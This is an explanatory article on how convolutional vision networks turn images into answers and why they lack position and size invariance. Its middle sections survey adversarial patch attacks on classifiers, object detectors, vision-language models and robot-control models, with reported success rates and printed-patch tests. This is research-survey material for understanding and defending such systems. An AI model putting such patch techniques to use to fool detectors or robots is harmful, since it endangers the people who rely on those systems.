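# Why a small local pattern can decide what a convolutional vision network sees

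## How does a convolutional network turn an image into one answer?

A convolutional network (CNN) is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. Engineers use CNNs to label photographs, find objects in street scenes and trace blood vessels in medical images. In the labelling task, called image classification, the network receives one image and returns one class from a fixed list. The standard benchmark, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

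A small printed patch can decide the class a CNN assigns to an image, even when the real object is in full view. This weakness is well documented, and most of the founding experiments on it date from 2017 to 2022 and used networks of that period. Many used ResNet-50, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) by He, Zhang and colleagues introduced. The 50 is the number of layers with learned weights. The network contains only a few kinds of step, so one can follow an image through it from pixels to class.

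### One filter, many positions

A filter is a small grid of numbers, its weights. To apply it at one position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and computes the sum again. This operation is convolution. Here is a 3×3 filter for a short diagonal line:

```
 1  -1  -1
-1   1  -1
-1  -1   1
```

And here is a tiny picture with two such lines in it, one at the top left and one at the bottom right:

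```
1  0  0  0  0  0  0
0  1  0  0  0  0  0
0  0  1  0  1  0  0
0  0  0  0  0  1  0
0  0  0  0  0  0  1
```

The filter fits into this picture at 15 positions, so it produces 15 numbers:

```
 3  -2   0  -1  -1
-2   2  -2   2  -2
-1  -1   0  -2   3
```

At the top left, the three 1s in the picture fall on the three 1s in the filter, so the sum is 3. One step to the right, two 1s fall on weights of −1, so the sum is −2. The second line, at the bottom right, also gives 3. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so the same line gives the same sum wherever it appears.

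The grid of outputs is called a feature map. A real layer has many filters, so each position in its feature map holds a list of numbers, one per filter, called the position's feature vector. ResNet also sets negative outputs to zero between layers (the ReLU function), which in the example would leave the two 3s and two weaker 2s. The next layer's filters run over this map instead of the pixels, so later layers can respond to combinations of lines, then to textures and parts of objects.

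An operation is equivariant if its output moves or changes along with its input. For example, when the diagonal line shifts by one column, the 3 in the map shifts by one column too. An operation is invariant if its output stays the same when the input shifts. The largest number in the map, for instance, is 3 wherever the line lies.

### From 224×224 pixels to a 7×7 grid

The filter above moved one pixel at a time. The size of that step is the stride, and a stride of 2 halves the width and height of the output grid. Strides above 1 also make the equivariance only approximate. ResNet-50 halves the grid five times. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels and a stride of 2. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window, again with a stride of 2. He and colleagues arranged the remaining convolutions in 16 blocks across four stages. Each block has a 1×1, a 3×3 and another 1×1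 convolution, and a shortcut adds the block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Only the 3×3 convolution brings in information from neighbouring positions, because the 1×1 convolutions mix the numbers at a single position.

As the grid shrinks, each position comes to depend on more of the image. The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width:

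$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ the stride of layer $i$. In words, each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by all the strides before it. The first layer of ResNet-50 gives 7 pixels. Max pooling adds 2 × 2 and brings the width to 11. By the last stage the accumulated stride is 32, so a single 3×3 convolution adds 64 pixels. The last column of the table follows from this formula.

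| Step | Grid | Numbers per position | Receptive field (width in pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224×224 | 3 | 1 |
| 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 | 7 |
| 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 56×56 | 64 | 11 |
| First stage, 3 blocks | 56×56 | 256 | 35 |
| Second stage, 4 blocks | 28×28 | 512 | 99 |
| Third stage, 6 blocks | 14×14 | 1,024 | 291 |
| Fourth stage, 3 blocks | 7×7 | 2,048 | 483 |

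A field 483 pixels wide is more than twice as wide as the image. Even in a corner of the 7×7 grid, a feature's field is centred near the corner of the image and extends 241 pixels in every direction, so all 49 positions of the last grid can, in principle, depend on every pixel. Fields this wide are normal for networks of that generation. Araujo and colleagues list 1,027 pixels for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 212 for the older VGG-16.

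### Forty-nine scores and their mean

The network now has 49 feature vectors and must turn them into one answer. Older CNNs put all the features of the last grid into one long list and fed it to fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output. These layers can take a lot of memory. In VGG-11, one of them needs a matrix of 25,088 × 4,096 weights, almost 400 megabytes, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling, which takes much less memory because it averages the feature vectors of all positions into one vector. ResNet-50 does this and is left with 2,048 averages, so its final layer needs only about two million weights for the 1,000 classes.

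Along with this saving, global average pooling discards the position of each feature. A fully connected layer can weigh a feature at the top left differently from the same feature at the bottom right, but not after this averaging. *Network In Network* notes that the step "sums out the spatial information" and presents this as an advantage, since the output then depends less on where the object lies.

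The final layer is a linear classifier. For each class it multiplies the 2,048 averages by that class's weights, adds the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the logit, the network's raw score for the class. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A class whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times its probability.

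Averaging and linear classification have a property that much of the research on patches relies on: their order makes no difference. Write $f_{ij}$ for the feature vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of the last grid, $w_c$ for the weights of class $c$ and $b_c$ for its bias. Then

$$z_c = w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\big(w_c \cdot f_{ij} + b_c\big)$$

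On the left side, the network averages the features and then classifies the average, while on the right it classifies each position separately and then averages the scores. The term in the last bracket is the local logit, the class score from a single position. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) presents both computations as ways to get the same logits and bases its defence on the second.

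For example, suppose a grid has four positions and two features, one for stripes and one for hooves. The feature values at the four positions are (1, 3), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The class "zebra" has a weight of 2 for stripes, a weight of 1 for hooves, and no bias. The average feature vector is (1, 2), so its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Scoring each position separately gives 5, 2, 4 and 5, which also average to 4.

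So the logit of a class in ResNet-50 is exactly the mean of 49 local scores. This identity holds only for logits. Because softmax is not linear, the mean of 49 local probabilities would generally differ from the network's output probability. The identity also fails for networks such as the original VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers with nonlinear steps between them.

The local scores carry quite a lot of information about where an object is. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) had already used the same exchange of sums to map where in an image the evidence for a class lay. Their networks had learned from whole-image labels alone, with no information about where the objects were, and they drew a box around the region with high local scores. With five guesses allowed per image, their best version missed the object in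 37.1% of ImageNet test images. AlexNet, an older network trained with hand-drawn boxes, missed in 34.2%, and GoogLeNet with the same kind of training missed in 26.7%.

### How much of the image each score really uses

The scores of the 49 features differ greatly from place to place, even though the receptive fields in the table allow every feature to depend on every pixel. The formula for the receptive field gives only the outer limit of what can affect a feature, called the theoretical receptive field. The scores can differ because pixels near the edge of that field have very little influence on the feature.

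Counting the routes from each pixel to the output shows why. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 1, which have a theoretical receptive field of 7×7 pixels. Along one dimension of that field, the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one.

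Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out the general case. They measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how strongly the output reacts to a slight change there. For $N$ layers with filters of width $k$, stride 1 and equal weights, they showed that the influence approaches a Gaussian bell curve around the centre, with a standard deviation of

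$$\sqrt{\frac{N(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The effective receptive field is the region with non-negligible influence. Its width grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical field's width grows in proportion to the depth. With 3×3 filters, 10 layers give a theoretical width of 21 pixels, and the influence has a standard deviation of about 2.6 pixels. With 40 layers, the theoretical width nearly quadruples to 81 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, to about 5.2.

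The derivation needs assumptions that no working network meets in full. It treats the layers as linear, with one channel and either the same weights throughout or random weights of similar variance. To include ReLU, Luo and colleagues also had to assume that its on-off pattern is independent of the weights. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, call the assumptions "quite strong", although they find that the result agrees well with experiments. When Luo and colleagues tested artificial networks of increasing depth, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. ResNet-50 departs further from the simple case because its strides widen the effective field and its shortcuts narrow it, so we can't calculate its field directly from the square-root rule.

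Measurements on trained networks are therefore more useful. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every part of a street scene. Training widened its effective field from about 100 pixels across to about 150, still far short of its theoretical field of 505. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Yu and colleagues report an effective radius of 71. They do not state the unit, but if it is pixels, the effective field is a disc covering a little under a third of a 224×224 image. Neighbouring positions of the last grid lie 32 pixels apart, so a spot in the middle of the image would fall within the effective fields of about 15 of the 49 positions, and within the theoretical fields of all of them.

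Newer work has mostly confirmed this picture for networks with small filters. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) used 50 ImageNet images enlarged to 1024×1024 pixels and found that adding layers to ResNet-101 did little to enlarge the effective field, whereas larger filters enlarged it with little extra computation. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) again found a small, roughly Gaussian field in ResNet-101. The large-filter networks in the same comparison had wide fields, but without the smooth fall-off from the centre. Even a network with large filters may leave much of its field unused. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) varied the filter size in U-Nets, a type of CNN common in medical imaging, and found that the networks used a smaller share of their theoretical field as the filters grew.

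### What an adversarial patch is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong output. In the classic form, the attacker may change every pixel of the image, but none by more than a small bound, usually written ε. The result is a faint perturbation across the whole image that people often can't see.

An adversarial patch is a confined image region whose pixels an attacker chooses freely in order to change the network's output. The limit applies to the area, and inside that area the colours can be as loud as the attacker likes. Xiang and colleagues write the altered image as

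$$x' = (1-p)\odot x + p\odot x''$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x''$ is the attacker's content, $p$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They allow the region to lie anywhere, including on top of the object. On a 224×224 image, a square patch with 5% of the area measures about 50×50 pixels, and the other 95% of the image stays exactly as it was.

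A faint perturbation acts on all 49 local scores at once, while a patch acts mainly on those whose effective receptive fields contain it. The patch is much more practical in the physical world. An attacker can hardly adjust every point of a real scene by a tiny amount, but anyone can print a sticker and put it on a table. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did this in *Adversarial Patch* to make a network label a photograph of a banana "toaster".

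## What can a small patch do to that answer?

Brown and colleagues used the network VGG-16 in their banana test. It classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence without the sticker, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table.

Brown and colleagues wanted a universal adversarial patch, one that works on many images and at many positions, so they did not design the sticker for this table in particular. They also wanted it to be targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. Many other attacks are neither universal nor targeted, and they work with much smaller patches.

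### One patch for every photograph

This formula describes the patch that Brown and colleagues were looking for:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch and $\hat y$ is the target class, such as "toaster". $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices of the image $x$, the position $l$ and the transformation $t$ (a change of scale and a rotation). $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the image with the transformed patch pasted in. The best patch gives the target class the highest average log-probability.

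The logarithm sharply lowers a patch's score for each image on which it fails. Suppose one patch brings the target class to 50% on each of two images, while another brings it to 99% on the first and 1% on the second. Both average 50%, but the mean logarithm is −0.69 for the first patch and −2.31 for the second. The formula therefore favours a patch that works fairly well on all the images. Because the average covers many images, the patch also can't depend on one particular background.

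The experiments used five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and black-box if not. Brown and colleagues compared four conditions:

- a white-box patch made for one network and tested on that network
- a white-box patch made for all five networks together, with its success averaged over the five
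- a black-box patch made for four of the networks and tested on the fifth
- a picture of a real toaster, as a control

Brown and colleagues pasted patches of each size into 400 random test images at random positions, then plotted how often they succeeded against the share of the image they covered. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) read these curves as showing that a white-box patch has to cover about 10% of the image, a square roughly 71 pixels wide on a 224×224 image, to succeed about 90% of the time. With 400 images, chance alone can move a 90% result by about 3 points either way. Brown and colleagues also made patches that looked like a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and on the same reading these had to cover about 35% of the image.

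The picture of a real toaster did much worse than the patches, so a patch must raise the toaster score by far more than a toaster of that size normally would. This comparison matters because Brown and colleagues say that their patches sometimes resemble the target class, which could make "toaster" a defensible answer. If that resemblance were the whole explanation, the picture of a real toaster should have worked at least as well.

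One picture of one object is a fairly weak control. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, ran a broader one on ResNet-50. They pasted natural images from randomly chosen target classes into other photographs, each covering 1/16 of the image area. The network's mean confidence in the target class was 0.0024, compared with the 0.001 it would give each class if it spread its confidence evenly over all 1,000. Optimised patches of the same size did far better, although their success varied a lot with the target class.

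The banana photograph is weaker evidence than the curves because it shows only one scene, and Brown and colleagues had made the patch for five networks, including VGG-16. They also tried the patch on Demitasse, a phone app for image recognition, without access to its network. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest that the effect may have been limited partly because they had not optimised the patch for printing.

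### Two per cent of the pixels

Karmon and colleagues dropped the requirement that a patch survive printing and tested how well a much smaller one could work. They used Inception-v3 with 299×299-pixel images and a 42×42-pixel patch, about 2% of the image. They put the patch near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object.

In their first experiment, they made a new patch for each combination of image, position and target class. They allowed pixel values outside the range of a real image, which they compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. In their second experiment, they made universal patches for 14 target classes, using 100 training images and random positions. They tested each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new images, with and without out-of-range pixel values.

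| Patch covering 2% of the image | Original answer lost | Target class ranked first | Target class at 90% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one image and position, unrealistic values | 98% | 91% | 79% |
| Universal, unrealistic values | 100% | 89% | 43% |
| Universal, realistic values | 78.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |

The first row comes from 110 attempts, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 100. When Karmon and colleagues moved one of these patches by a single pixel, the network returned to its original answer with high confidence. The universal patches were not this sensitive to position, and the drawback of making them universal appears mainly in the last column.

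How well a universal patch worked also depended on the image's class and the target class. With realistic pixel values, patches on images of bananas gave "baseball" a mean score of 0.98 but "volcano" only 0.06. On images of academic gowns, "baseball" reached only 0.18 and no other target got above 0.02. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a class with a distinctive local structure, like the surface of a baseball, is an easier target than one that people recognise by its overall shape, but 14 target classes are too few to confirm this.

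Karmon and colleagues also checked whether the network's gradients could be used to locate the patch. For each patched image, they computed which pixels would have to change to restore the original answer or remove the wrong one. The 42×42 square with the strongest changes overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases. They take this as evidence against Brown and colleagues' view that a patch works because it is much more salient to the network than real objects. The test is indirect, however, because a gradient shows where a slight change would have the most effect, which need not be the region that caused the error.

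The size of a patch means little unless one also knows the task. The easiest task is to turn one image into any wrong class, with a patch made for that image alone. Su and colleagues did this on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 by changing a single pixel, or 0.1% of the image. According to Karmon and colleagues, the single-pixel change worked for about 70% of images, and for 20% to 30% when the attacker had to reach a chosen class. The hardest task is to reach a chosen class on every image, at every position, scale and rotation, and on a network that the attacker has never had access to. The universal patches in *LaVAN* lie in between, because Karmon and colleagues had full access to the network and did not vary the patch's scale or rotation. The 2% patches in *LaVAN* and Brown's 10% patches were therefore made for different tasks.

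### Does a patch mainly need to be large?

An object detector gives a separate box and label to each object it finds in an image. Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to do much less harm to a detector, because it would report a toaster where the patch is and still find everything else. *DPatch* (2018) confirmed this for the detector Faster R-CNN, which still recognised all the other objects when an image contained a patch of Brown's kind. The paper then presented patches designed for detectors, which did disrupt detection.

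The success of such patches clearly depends on their size. In *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), the success rate stayed at or below 50% for patches smaller than 60×60 pixels (about 2% of the image). It exceeded 90% at 100×100 pixels (5.78%), and larger patches did little better. The researchers compared every patch with a plain white one of the same size in the same place, so objects that the patch merely covered did not inflate the result. This part of the study used only eight images.

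In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) argues that attacks on detectors have become more successful over the years mainly because the patches have grown, and that other improvements get too much credit. To test this, he made two patterns to fool the detector YOLOv2, one optimised at 30% of the size of the box around a person and the other at 20%. He had each printed on T-shirts in two sizes, filmed one person wearing the shirts from 2 metres away, and counted the frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

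| Pattern | Printed at 35×25 cm | Printed at 25×19 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised at 30% of the box | 43% | 22% |
| Optimised at 20% of the box | 0% | 2% |

A shirt with a plain checkerboard scored 0%. Cutting the first pattern's area by about half also cut its success rate by about half, which fits the argument. But the second pattern also failed at the full 35×25 cm, so area can't fully explain the results. Niederhut calls the results mixed and suggests that optimisation may work badly at very small sizes.

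His next shirt repeated a small element over the entire fabric, and the detector missed its wearer in 89% of frames, a much larger gain than in the first experiment. But he had also changed how he optimised the pattern, so the gain doesn't show the effect of area alone. The earlier results he collected don't show a clear trend with area either. In printed tests against YOLOv2, a patch on part of a shirt had reached 63%, a whole shirt 50% and a large poster 70%.

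Niederhut also tried to replicate three published clothing attacks. None of them made YOLOv2, YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN miss the wearer in a meaningful share of frames (the success rate was 0% every time). The originals may well have worked as reported, because he had copied the patterns from screenshots of the papers and printed them at sizes that may have differed from the originals. Rescaling alone can ruin such a pattern. When he shrank the test images of his own shirt to a quarter of their width and height, its success rate fell from 89% to 7%. The failed replications do show that a pattern's success in one lab is a poor guide to how a copy will perform with another printer, camera and wearer.

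### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In newer tests, image classifiers remain vulnerable when the attacker can tailor the patch to the network and the image. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, took 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and made a separate patch for each image to change the network's answer to "toaster". Patches covering 14% of the image succeeded on 99.5% of images for ResNet-50 and 99.1% for VGG-16. Success rates were similar for two sizes of the Swin Transformer (99.6% and 99.4%), a newer kind of network that combines information from different parts of an image by attention instead of convolution. On the larger Swin network, patches covering 2% of the image succeeded 72.2% of the time, and those covering 4% or more succeeded at least 90.7% of the time.

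These patches were also hard to see. Dutta and Zhang placed them where people notice changes least and kept the basic colour of each pixel. They then showed pairs of clean and patched images to 28 people with a background in machine learning, who picked out the patched image only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older method. So an attacker may use loud colours in a patch but doesn't need them, at least when the patch has to work on only one image.

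Results for vision transformers vary widely between tests. *Vision Transformers* (2025) adapted a patch method designed for CNNs and tried it on two versions of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33.4% for one version and to 59.6% for the other. The paper links the difference to how each version was pretrained. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), ready-made patches that Pintor and colleagues had published in 2023 succeeded on ViT-B/16 0.71% of the time. Adding random noise to the images raised this to 4–6%.

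The two papers used different patches and images, so we can't attribute the whole gap to tailoring. But Niederhut's results also suggest that tailoring matters, since the pattern he made for YOLOv2 never worked on YOLOv3. A network can still be attacked when its weights are secret. Dutta and Zhang also attacked five CNNs without using their weights, by sending each one up to 12,000 queries per image and observing the answers. They caused a wrong answer in 89% to 97% of cases, although they didn't try to reach a chosen class in these attacks.

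Printing usually weakens a patch. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), object detectors had an average confidence of 0.97 without a patch. A digital patch lowered it to 0.66, but the printed version lowered it only to 0.90. The paper attributes the difference to colour errors in printing and constant small changes in what the camera records.

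*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) has the best recent figures for printed patches on a classifier. Yuan and Zhang attached patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object about 305 times from different places. They made each patch for its object from a single view, and it covered 20% of the object. A vision transformer gave the attacker's chosen answer in 45.26% of all photographs, with rates from almost zero to 67% depending on distance and angle. This is a much more useful estimate of what a printed patch achieves than the single banana photograph of 2017, though only for patches tailored to one scene.

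Two other tests with printed images had higher success rates on easier or narrower tasks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a rate of close to 80% for printed traffic signs, but the attacker had full access to the network, which labels only traffic signs. Dutta and Zhang reached 70% with printed patches, but they counted any wrong answer as a success and used just 25 photographs.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image or describe it in words, are vulnerable too. The clearest measurements come from infrared images. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a universal patch on several of these models and had GPT-5 grade their answers from 0 to 100. BLIP-2's score fell from 65.83 to 47.34, while three older infrared patterns lowered it by only 5 to 8 points. The answers remained fluent but often named the wrong subject or action. For ordinary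 images, *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) reports successful attacks on BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5. These attacks were mainly digital, and the paper says universal patches that work across very different images are still difficult to make. Both models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

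Some researchers have attached such models to robots. A vision-language-action model receives a camera image and an instruction, and outputs the robot's next movement. In simulations for *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attacker with full access to the model OpenVLA had modest success with patches covering up to 1% of the image. The success rate was 77% at 2% of the image and 99% at 5%. Patches need to be larger to work on a model other than the one they were made for. For *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), researchers made a universal patch on one model and tested it on a related one. The robot still completed 79.75% of its tasks when the patch covered 3% of the image, 61.50% at 5%, and 20.75% at 10%.

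The effect carries over to a real robot arm. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes tests of a printed 18×18 cm patch on an arm controlled by OpenVLA. With the patch mounted in the workspace, facing the overhead camera, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

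## Does the network find a pattern at any position and any size?

Convolution does not guarantee that a CNN will recognise a pattern at any position and size, although many of the patches in these tests worked almost wherever the attacker put them. Shifting a pattern leaves a modern CNN's final response unchanged only if the network never skips positions, and nearly all of them do. Nothing in convolution makes the response independent of the pattern's size. In the 1980s, Kunihiko Fukushima made claims about both position and size for the neocognitron, a forerunner of modern CNNs. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) quotes his claim that shifting a pattern did not affect the network's final response at all, and that slightly changing its size did not either.

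### Position, with and without stride

Suppose that every layer has a stride of 1, and let $r(x)$ be the output of one feature detector at position $x$. If the image shifts by $\delta$, the whole feature map shifts by $\delta$ too, so the output at $x$ becomes $r(x-\delta)$. Global pooling adds up the outputs at all positions:

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

Both sums contain the same numbers in a different order, so the pooled feature stays the same. ReLU doesn't change this because it acts on each position separately. Azulay and Weiss emphasise that this holds for every pattern, including patterns that look nothing like the training images. The whole pattern must stay within the image, though, because any part that moves past the edge no longer contributes to the sum.

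A stride of 2 keeps only every second output, so a network can miss a pattern that moves by one step. Across a row of seven positions, a detector that responds only when its pattern is exactly at the centre of its field might output 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The stride keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, which add up to 1. If the pattern moves one step to the right, the 1 moves to the fourth position and is dropped, so the total is 0 even though the whole pattern is still visible.

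Apart from effects at the edges, shifting a pattern by a multiple of the total stride leaves the network's output unchanged, because the pattern lines up with the grid in the same way as before. ResNet-50 has a total stride of 32, so its exact invariance covers only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one in 1,024 of all possible shifts. For Inception-ResNet-v2, Azulay and Weiss put the total stride at 60 and the share at one in 3,600.

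There is a way around this if the feature map varies slowly enough from one position to the next. The values that remain then determine the ones that the stride removed:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the positions that remain, and $B$ is a fixed interpolation curve. Adding up over all $x$ gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i) = K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is the same for every remaining position. The sum over the remaining positions is therefore just the full sum divided by a constant, and the full sum doesn't change when the image shifts. The sampling theorem sets the condition for this: the grid needs at least two samples per cycle of the finest ripple in the map. With a stride of 2, no ripple may be shorter than four positions.

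Engineers can meet this condition at any one layer by blurring the map before subsampling it. But the next layer can undo the benefit, as an example from Azulay and Weiss shows. The blur spreads each 1 into the values 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The second row of the table is the case described above, which has no blur.

| Step | Pattern at position 3 | Total | Pattern at position 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
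| Detector output | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Every second value, no blur | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Blurred output | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 |
| Every second blurred value | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 |
| Values of 5 or less set to zero | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The last row stands for a ReLU with a threshold. Blurring keeps the two totals equal, but the threshold makes them differ again. This couldn't happen in a purely linear network. Whether it happens in a real CNN depends on the learned weights and biases, so blurring alone can't guarantee invariance.

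### What one pixel does in practice

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel change alters the answer. They took six ready-made ImageNet networks from two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch, and gave each network 1,000 random images. They made the change in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
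- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, put it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours taken from nearby parts of the photograph.
- They put the small photograph on black and enlarged it by one pixel instead of moving it.

People can't see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs, but the networks' top answer changed in up to about 30% of cases. The table gives the rates for the first two methods on five of the six networks.

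| Network | Cropped photograph moved | Small photograph on black moved |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The two versions of ResNet-50 differ about as much as different architectures do, so the exact rate depends on more than the architecture. Some answers may have changed only because two classes were nearly tied. To check this, Azulay and Weiss measured how far the probability of the original top class moved. The average was between 3 and 9 percentage points, including images whose answer stayed the same. They fixed the change in advance and counted how often it altered the answer, rather than searching for a harmful shift as an attacker would.

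A network with full translation invariance would cope with small photographs on black backgrounds even though they are rare in training, because the proof above doesn't depend on the images being familiar. These networks seem to have learned only to tolerate shifts of images like the ones in their training set.

Training may teach a network to tolerate small shifts in a pattern's position but not large changes in its position or size. Developers usually train on random crops, so the network sees each photograph at many slightly different offsets. But the photographs themselves are often framed alike. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle, so a network can classify them correctly without learning to recognize a small terrier in a corner.

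Two further experiments support this explanation. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the embedded photograph from about 100 pixels to about 220, close to the size used in training, the rate of changed answers in the newer networks fell from about 30% to about 10%. They also compared each test image with its ten most similar training images to measure how typical it was. The answer almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. The second result is stronger evidence because all the images were ordinary crops, so unfamiliar black borders can't explain it.

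Stride also makes the network sensitive to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the features of earlier and later layers. Those that used early layers changed their answer in under 5% of cases after a one-pixel shift, and the rate rose with depth, as the network subsampled more.

### Why the obvious remedies helped only in part

In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed adding a blur before each subsampling step. This made networks considerably more invariant to shifts on the small images of CIFAR-10, but the gain on ImageNet was much smaller. Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this blur and found that shifting a small photograph on a black background by one pixel still changed the answer in about 15% of cases, and in 20% for atypical crops. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps, for the reason shown in the last row of the blur example.

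The other remedy is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Azulay and Weiss trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without augmentation, with images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and with images enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation helped mainly with test images altered in the same way. They found no sign that the network had learned a general rule that position doesn't matter.

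Removing the stride works. A small CNN without subsampling was perfectly invariant on CIFAR-10, even for image sizes it had never seen, and was about as accurate (80%) as its counterpart with stride. But removing the stride from a large network requires far more computation. The last grid of ResNet-50 would have 224×224 positions instead of 7×7, which is 1,024 times as many. Azulay and Weiss also warn that forcing full invariance might lower accuracy on datasets like ImageNet, where position carries some information because photographers centre their subjects.

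### A filter has a size of its own

With size, the trouble begins at the first filter. The 3×3 filter for a short diagonal line, used as an example earlier, gave a sum of 3 when it met its line. Here is the same line at twice the size:

```
1  1  0  0  0  0
1  1  0  0  0  0
0  0  1  1  0  0
0  0  1  1  0  0
0  0  0  0  1  1
0  0  0  0  1  1
```

The filter fits into this picture at 16 positions, and the sums are:

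```
 1   0  -2  -1
 0   1  -2  -2
-2  -2   1   0
-1  -2   0   1
```

The highest sum is now 1, although the line is larger and easier to see. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a filter finds a plus-shaped pattern after a shift but doesn't respond at all when the plus is twice as large.

Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders (2019), in *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*, put the general rule into one equation:

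$$L_s[f] \star \psi_\sigma = L_s[f \star \psi_{\sigma/s}]$$

Here $f$ is the image, $L_s$ enlarges it by a factor $s$, $\psi_\sigma$ is a filter of size $\sigma$, and $\star$ is convolution. The left side applies the filter to the enlarged image. The right side gives the same result by applying a filter $s$ times smaller to the original image and enlarging the output. So when an object doubles in size, the network responds as if its filters were half as large. To respond as before, it would need a second set of filters, twice as large.

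An ordinary CNN can learn such extra filters if its training images show objects at many sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, tested how far a network's tolerance to size extends. They rescaled handwritten digits to sizes from one half to 8, where size 1 was the original 28×28-pixel image, and put each digit in the centre of a 112×112-pixel image. They then trained an ordinary CNN and networks with built-in tolerance to size on 50,000 digits of a single size, and tested them on all the sizes.

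### How to build in tolerance to size

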